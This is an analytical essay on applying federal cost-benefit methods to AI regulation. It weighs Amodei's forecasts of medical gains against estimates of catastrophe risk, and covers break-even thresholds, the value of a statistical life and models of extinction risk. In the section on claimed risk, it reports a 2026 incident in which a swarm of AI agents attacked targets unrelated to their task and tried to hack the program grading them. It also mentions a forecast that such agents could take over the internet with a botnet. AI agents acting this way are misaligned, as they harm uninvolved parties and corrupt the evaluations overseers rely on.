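One of the best-known claims about what AI could do for health comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicts that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

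For the causal link, he argues that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. From this he guesses that AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The argument is reasonable, but the tenfold figure is his own judgement, and he runs a company that sells AI. An agency would want estimates from biologists without that financial interest.

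His baseline is what human biologists would achieve unaided, which is the right comparison. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, which would cut them by 87 percent over a century. He thinks reductions of 95 percent or more are possible, but at that rate even a 95 percent reduction would take about 148 years. His cancer forecast therefore requires somewhat more progress than a compressed century would deliver at the current pace.

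An agency also has to check whether the claimed benefit is a final outcome. In its 2023 guidance on cost-effectiveness, OMB preferred final outcomes, such as lives saved, to intermediate ones, such as tons of pollution or cases of disease. A discovery is an intermediate output, because patients benefit only after someone turns it into a treatment, tests it, manufactures it and delivers it.

In software, much of the gain in writing code can be lost before the code ships. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar, equally active developers from the same calendar week a year earlier, to keep hidden AI use in the comparison group from distorting the results.

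| Measure | After adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. This comparison slightly overstates the gap because only the commit figure includes the most autonomous tools. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's account of the study from the MIT Sloan School of Management, notes that the researchers did not estimate releases for those tools, which cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose 140 percent.

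Releases are not a final outcome either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Still, an agency that counted lines of code as the benefit of AI would have greatly overstated the gain to users.

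The researchers explain the drop-off with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

With the same human effort, ten times as much code raises output by 26 percent, and unlimited code raises it by almost exactly the same amount. If discoveries and clinical trials combined the way code and human effort do, ten times as many discoveries would yield about a quarter more treatments until trials also expanded.

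Amodei anticipated part of this objection. He writes that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the effect. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He also expects many projects to run at once and better laboratory models to replace some human trials. Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not hold outside software. The study is a good reason to demand evidence about each later stage, but it doesn't refute the medical forecast.

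On probability, Amodei gives no figure in his main argument and says that everything he predicts "could very easily be wrong." An agency would have to build a probability from the steps. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that powerful AI arrives soon, and a 50 percent chance of each of three further steps: that it speeds up discovery tenfold, that trials keep pace, and that the treatments reach most patients. The whole chain then has a probability of

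0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 percent.

An agency also has to choose which of Amodei's timelines to use, because a benefit that arrives in 2045 is worth less today than the same benefit in 2033. In 2024 he counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026 or much later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), his September essay calling for slower development, says AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years," without tying that period to when powerful AI arrives.

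The last question is how much of the benefit a year's delay would lose. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year. Suppose AI would reduce this to 30,000, a fall of 95 percent, and the rule moves the whole decline back by one year. The extra deaths, added up over all the years of the decline, are then

600,000 − 30,000 = 570,000.

The speed of the decline doesn't change that total. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values each statistical life at $14.1 million for 2026, which puts the loss at about $8 trillion before discounting. This is an upper estimate, because cancer deaths would keep falling a little without AI and many of the patients are old. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) also gives a value of $611,000 for each additional year of life. If the average patient gained ten years, the loss would be about $3.5 trillion.

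The $8 trillion also assumes that the claim is certain and that holding back models delays all medical progress by the same amount. Scientists would still have the previous year's models, and laboratories would still be busy with existing drugs. If the claim has a 10 percent chance of being right and only a fifth of the delay passes through to patients, the expected loss is

0.1 × 0.2 × $8 trillion = $160 billion.

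Neither fraction has evidence behind it, but both are easier to argue about than the phrase "50 to 100 years of progress."

### Testing the claimed risk

Amodei has also published a forecast of harm. In his September essay, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

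The causal link starts from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident earlier in 2026, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate in attacks nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that a more capable swarm could keep control of the whole internet, because that depends on how defenders respond. Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best tools for defence.

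The forecast describes outcomes better than the medical one because it is already in dollars, but it also lacks a probability. "Could" might mean a 1 percent chance or a 50 percent chance.

How much of the harm a delay would prevent is disputed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is far shorter than that, it argues, this would probably also require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a single year of delay might achieve much less than a proportional share of the risk reduction.

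An agency would also have to subtract any risk that the rule creates. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If the delay cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by American models by 0.5 percentage points but raised the chance of one caused by foreign models by 0.3, the agency could credit the rule with a net reduction of only 0.2 points. Under the 2003 Circular, the agency should hold both estimates to the same standard of evidence.

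In the same essay he argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability. An RIA measures how much a regulation would change that risk, which expert surveys on the overall chance of catastrophe don't show. The surveys do provide a ceiling on the reduction, because a safeguard cannot remove more risk than exists without it.

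Even if the botnet forecast is right, it does not justify an expensive delay by itself. If the botnet would do $300 billion of damage, a rule that cost $300 billion would break even only if the attack were certain without the rule and impossible with it. Justifying a long delay on economic grounds would take a much larger catastrophe, and there is less evidence for those. The pattern is similar in medicine, where the gains researchers have measured so far are small compared with the forecasts.

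### A break-even calculation

The following figures are an illustration and not an estimate of either side. Suppose a year's delay costs 1 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), or about $300 billion, and the catastrophe would kill one million people. At a round $13 million per statistical life, the rule breaks even when it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by

$300 billion ÷ (1,000,000 × $13 million) = 0.023,

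or 2.3 percentage points. If the forgone benefit has only a 10 percent chance of being real, its expected value is $30 billion and the required reduction is 0.23 points.

The official values of a statistical life are now slightly higher. Kearsley gives an HHS value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates as prices and incomes change, gives $14.2 million. At the low, central and high HHS values, the $300 billion delay would have to reduce the risk by 4.5, 2.1 or 1.4 percentage points to break even.

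The next table uses the central HHS value and four possible costs. The $160 billion and $8 trillion costs come from the cancer example, the first with the adjustments for probability and delay and the second without them. The cells show the required cut in probability, in percentage points.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Monetized loss | $30 billion cost | $160 billion cost | $300 billion cost | $8 trillion cost |
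|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.4 trillion | 2.1 | 11 | 21 | Impossible |
| 1 million | $14 trillion | 0.21 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 57 |
| 10 million | $141 trillion | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 5.7 |
| Everyone in the US (340 million) | $4,800 trillion | 0.0006 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.17 |

The possible thresholds differ by a factor of almost 100,000, while the low and high official values of a life differ by a factor of only about three. An agency would therefore learn more from studying which catastrophes are plausible than from refining the value of a life. It should also not report a result as precise as 2.13 points, since, as OMB warned in 2023, an estimate usually cannot be more precise than its most uncertain component.

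The threshold of 0.23 points can mislead, because it discounts the claimed benefit of AI for weak evidence but does nothing similar to the claimed risk. Let F be the forgone benefit if the optimists are right, L the loss in a catastrophe, and d the cut in its probability if the people who warn of it are right about the danger. If b is the chance that the optimists are right and r the chance that the people giving the warning are, the rule passes when

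r × d × L > b × F,

which means that

d > (b ÷ r) × (F ÷ L).

If both claims have a 10 percent chance of being right, the two probabilities cancel and the threshold returns to 2.3 points. Scepticism changes the result only when an analyst applies more of it to one claim than to the other. An agency that discounts either the medical forecasts or the catastrophe as speculative therefore has to say how much it discounted the other.

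### Where the value of a statistical life stops working

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks. EPA stresses that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

If people's willingness to pay rose in a straight line with the risk, the current HHS figure would imply the following.

| Reduction in one person's risk of death | Implied payment |
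|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $141 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,410 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,100 |
| 1 in 100 | $141,000 |

Someone who earns $60,000 might pay the first two amounts. The third would take nearly a quarter of a year's income, and the fourth more than two years' worth. The straight line has to bend at some point because people run out of money.

So the VSL becomes unreliable when a rule changes each person's risk by a lot, not whenever the death toll is large. In the example with one million deaths, the $300 billion cost is about $880 per American for a reduction in risk of about one in 16,000, which is an ordinary size for this kind of valuation. But if a safeguard cut the chance that everyone dies by 10 percentage points, the VSL would put its value at about $480 trillion, or 16 times a year's GDP. No country could pay that, and the figure means only that the safeguard is worth a great deal.

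A second problem affects even small changes in risk. The workers whose wages underlie the VSL accept a risk to themselves while the rest of society carries on. Multiplying deaths by the VSL therefore treats one disaster that kills a million people like a million separate accidents. In the disaster, survivors might also lose their families, hospitals and government, and after an extinction there would be no survivors or later generations. The VSL leaves out these losses, so it is likely to be too low for such an event. Because it is also too high for very large changes in individual risk, an agency cannot correct both problems with a single multiplier.

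OMB wrote in 2023 that the primary analysis should in many cases focus on effects on US citizens and residents. A global catastrophe would kill far more foreigners than Americans, but AI medicines would also help far more foreigners. Excluding effects abroad therefore reduces both the benefits and the harms counted, though not necessarily in the same proportion.

### Growth, extinction and fat tails

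Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, models how much people gain from becoming richer instead of applying the VSL linearly. In his simplest case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society chooses how many years, T, to use AI before stopping for good. He sets the value of a year of life at about six times annual consumption, in line with the usual VSL.

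If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the best T is the one that maximizes

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

The first part is the chance of surviving T years, and the second is well-being if people survive. The answer is T = 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times as high, and there has been a one-in-three chance of extinction.

The result depends on ε, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. OMB used ε in its 2023 formula for risk aversion. The first and last rows below follow Jones's example, and the middle row applies the same method to OMB's figure of 1.4.

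| ε | Years of AI | Chance of extinction | Consumption at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times |
| 1.4 | 9.6 | 9% | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times |

When ε is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and people already have six-sevenths of it. Even infinite wealth would therefore not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. When ε is 1 but the annual risk is 2 percent, society should never start. Small changes in assumptions that nobody can observe reduce the recommended period from 40 years to zero.

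Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives, and finds that people should then accept much larger risks, because extra years of life remain valuable to someone who is already rich, while extra consumption adds little. This supports including the cancer example in the analysis. An agency that counted only GDP could badly understate the cost of delay. But Jones models a choice between using AI and stopping, so the model does not directly measure the value of a delay that makes AI safer.

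*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) compares AI with the COVID pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In most versions of the paper's model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even if people care only about themselves. This conclusion depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which is also the number missing from the break-even table.

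Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the government's methods in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They project that a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 340 million Americans, a 0.1-point reduction equals 340,000 statistical lives saved. The benefit is about $4.8 trillion at the current HHS value of a statistical life, or twelve times the cost.

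The calculation is a fair use of the VSL, since each person's risk falls by at most one in a thousand and the cost per person is about $1,200. It also gives no weight to future generations, so readers who distrust arguments about the distant future can still accept it. But the 0.1-point reduction in risk is the two philosophers' judgement. Their measures would still pass a cost-benefit test if the true reduction were a tenth of that, but not if it were a twentieth. The result also doesn't apply to a one-year delay, which would have a different effect.

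*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, explains why such sums may never converge. It studies "fat-tailed" probability distributions, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly. Suppose a catastrophe that kills one million people has a probability of 1 percent, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes it only five times less likely.

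| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 40,000 |

Each more extreme outcome is less likely but adds more to the expected total, so the result depends mostly on the most extreme case, which has the least evidence. Weitzman showed that with a fat enough tail and common assumptions about risk aversion, the expected loss has no limit. An analyst then has to cap the loss, and the choice of cap determines the estimate. Certainty equivalents for near-total losses have the same problem.

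William Nordhaus of Yale University replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that people don't give up everything to avoid tiny risks of ruin. His reply is a good reason not to read Weitzman's result as requiring unlimited spending, but it doesn't help an analyst choose the cap. For AI, reporting the break-even figure separately for each size of catastrophe, as the earlier table does, at least shows readers how much the most extreme row matters.

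In his 2014 essay *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein distinguishes risk, where officials can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. He writes that the hardest problems, including catastrophes of unknown probability, came up rarely when he ran OIRA, and that agencies usually had standard methods for them. An AI rule would be one of the rare cases, and no standard method exists for it yet.

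*Maximin* (2020) examines the maximin rule, under which officials choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The paper rejects the rule for most regulation, because a government that always guarded against the worst case would give up large benefits to prevent very unlikely harms. But it says the rule can be reasonable under true uncertainty, when officials cannot assign probabilities, if one option has a catastrophic worst case and avoiding that option does not cost too much.

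A one-year delay might meet the condition on cost if it cost $30 billion, but would not at $8 trillion. Comparing the worst cases is harder. If a foreign developer could cause the same catastrophe while American models are delayed, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to choose the delay. Maximin works better for safeguards that every leading developer would adopt.

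### Whether the rules lean towards innovation or caution

Someone could argue that the Circular favours innovation because companies can document lost sales and idle data centres, while there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with those losses. The 2003 text also assumes risk neutrality and encourages more research before costly rules. The cost budget in Executive Order 14192 counts what a safeguard costs but not the harm it prevents. Releasing a new model generally needs no federal approval, so the government can leave a danger unaddressed for years without having to write an RIA.

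The usual reply is that the largest gains from AI are also hard to document, just as the gains from cellular phones were before anyone had bought one. A company's lost revenue is also a poor measure of what patients lose. The effect of regulatory inaction depends on the law too, since inaction held back commercial drones and voice mail.

The case that the rules favour caution is that almost any safeguard passes a cost-benefit test if the scenario involves enough deaths. To break even, a rule that cost $300 billion would need to reduce the chance of national extinction by only 0.006 percentage points, and nobody could show that it hadn't. Supporters could repeat the argument for each further safeguard and so count the same benefit more than once, as can happen when several layers of airport security are each credited with averting the same attack.

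The 2003 exemption for "highly speculative" side effects may add to this, because it does not extend to a rule's main benefit. If an agency classed delayed cures as a side effect, it could mention them briefly while analyzing the catastrophe at length. The requirement of equal standards for side effects is the best answer, and the formula with b and r shows what it would mean in numbers. It also helps to make an agency state the total risk before claiming any reduction, because that total sets a ceiling that prevents the agency from counting the same reduction separately for each of ten safeguards.

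People on both sides also appeal to irreversibility. The permanence of extinction is a strong reason to wait a year when evaluators would learn something useful in that time. But some losses from waiting are permanent too. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. An agency should count such deaths as permanent losses and estimate how many a delay to one generation of models would cause.

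The 2003 Circular therefore leaves each agency to choose which catastrophes to include, how much to discount each claim, and how much of a delay to assume reaches patients. How far the method leans in either direction depends on these choices. Sunstein describes how the government once dealt with a similar problem. OIRA and the Council of Economic Advisers convened a group from many agencies, which set a common value for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. The central value was $21.40 in 2010, within a range of $4.70 to $64.90, and a later group raised it to about $36 in 2013. Agencies had to use these figures even if they disagreed with them.

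A similar group could set common scenarios for AI, with ranges for deaths, probabilities and forgone benefits, before any agency had a rule to defend. That would stop one agency from assuming a million deaths and another from assuming none. The figures would still rest largely on judgement, and a later administration could discard them, as OMB largely did with the carbon values in 2025.
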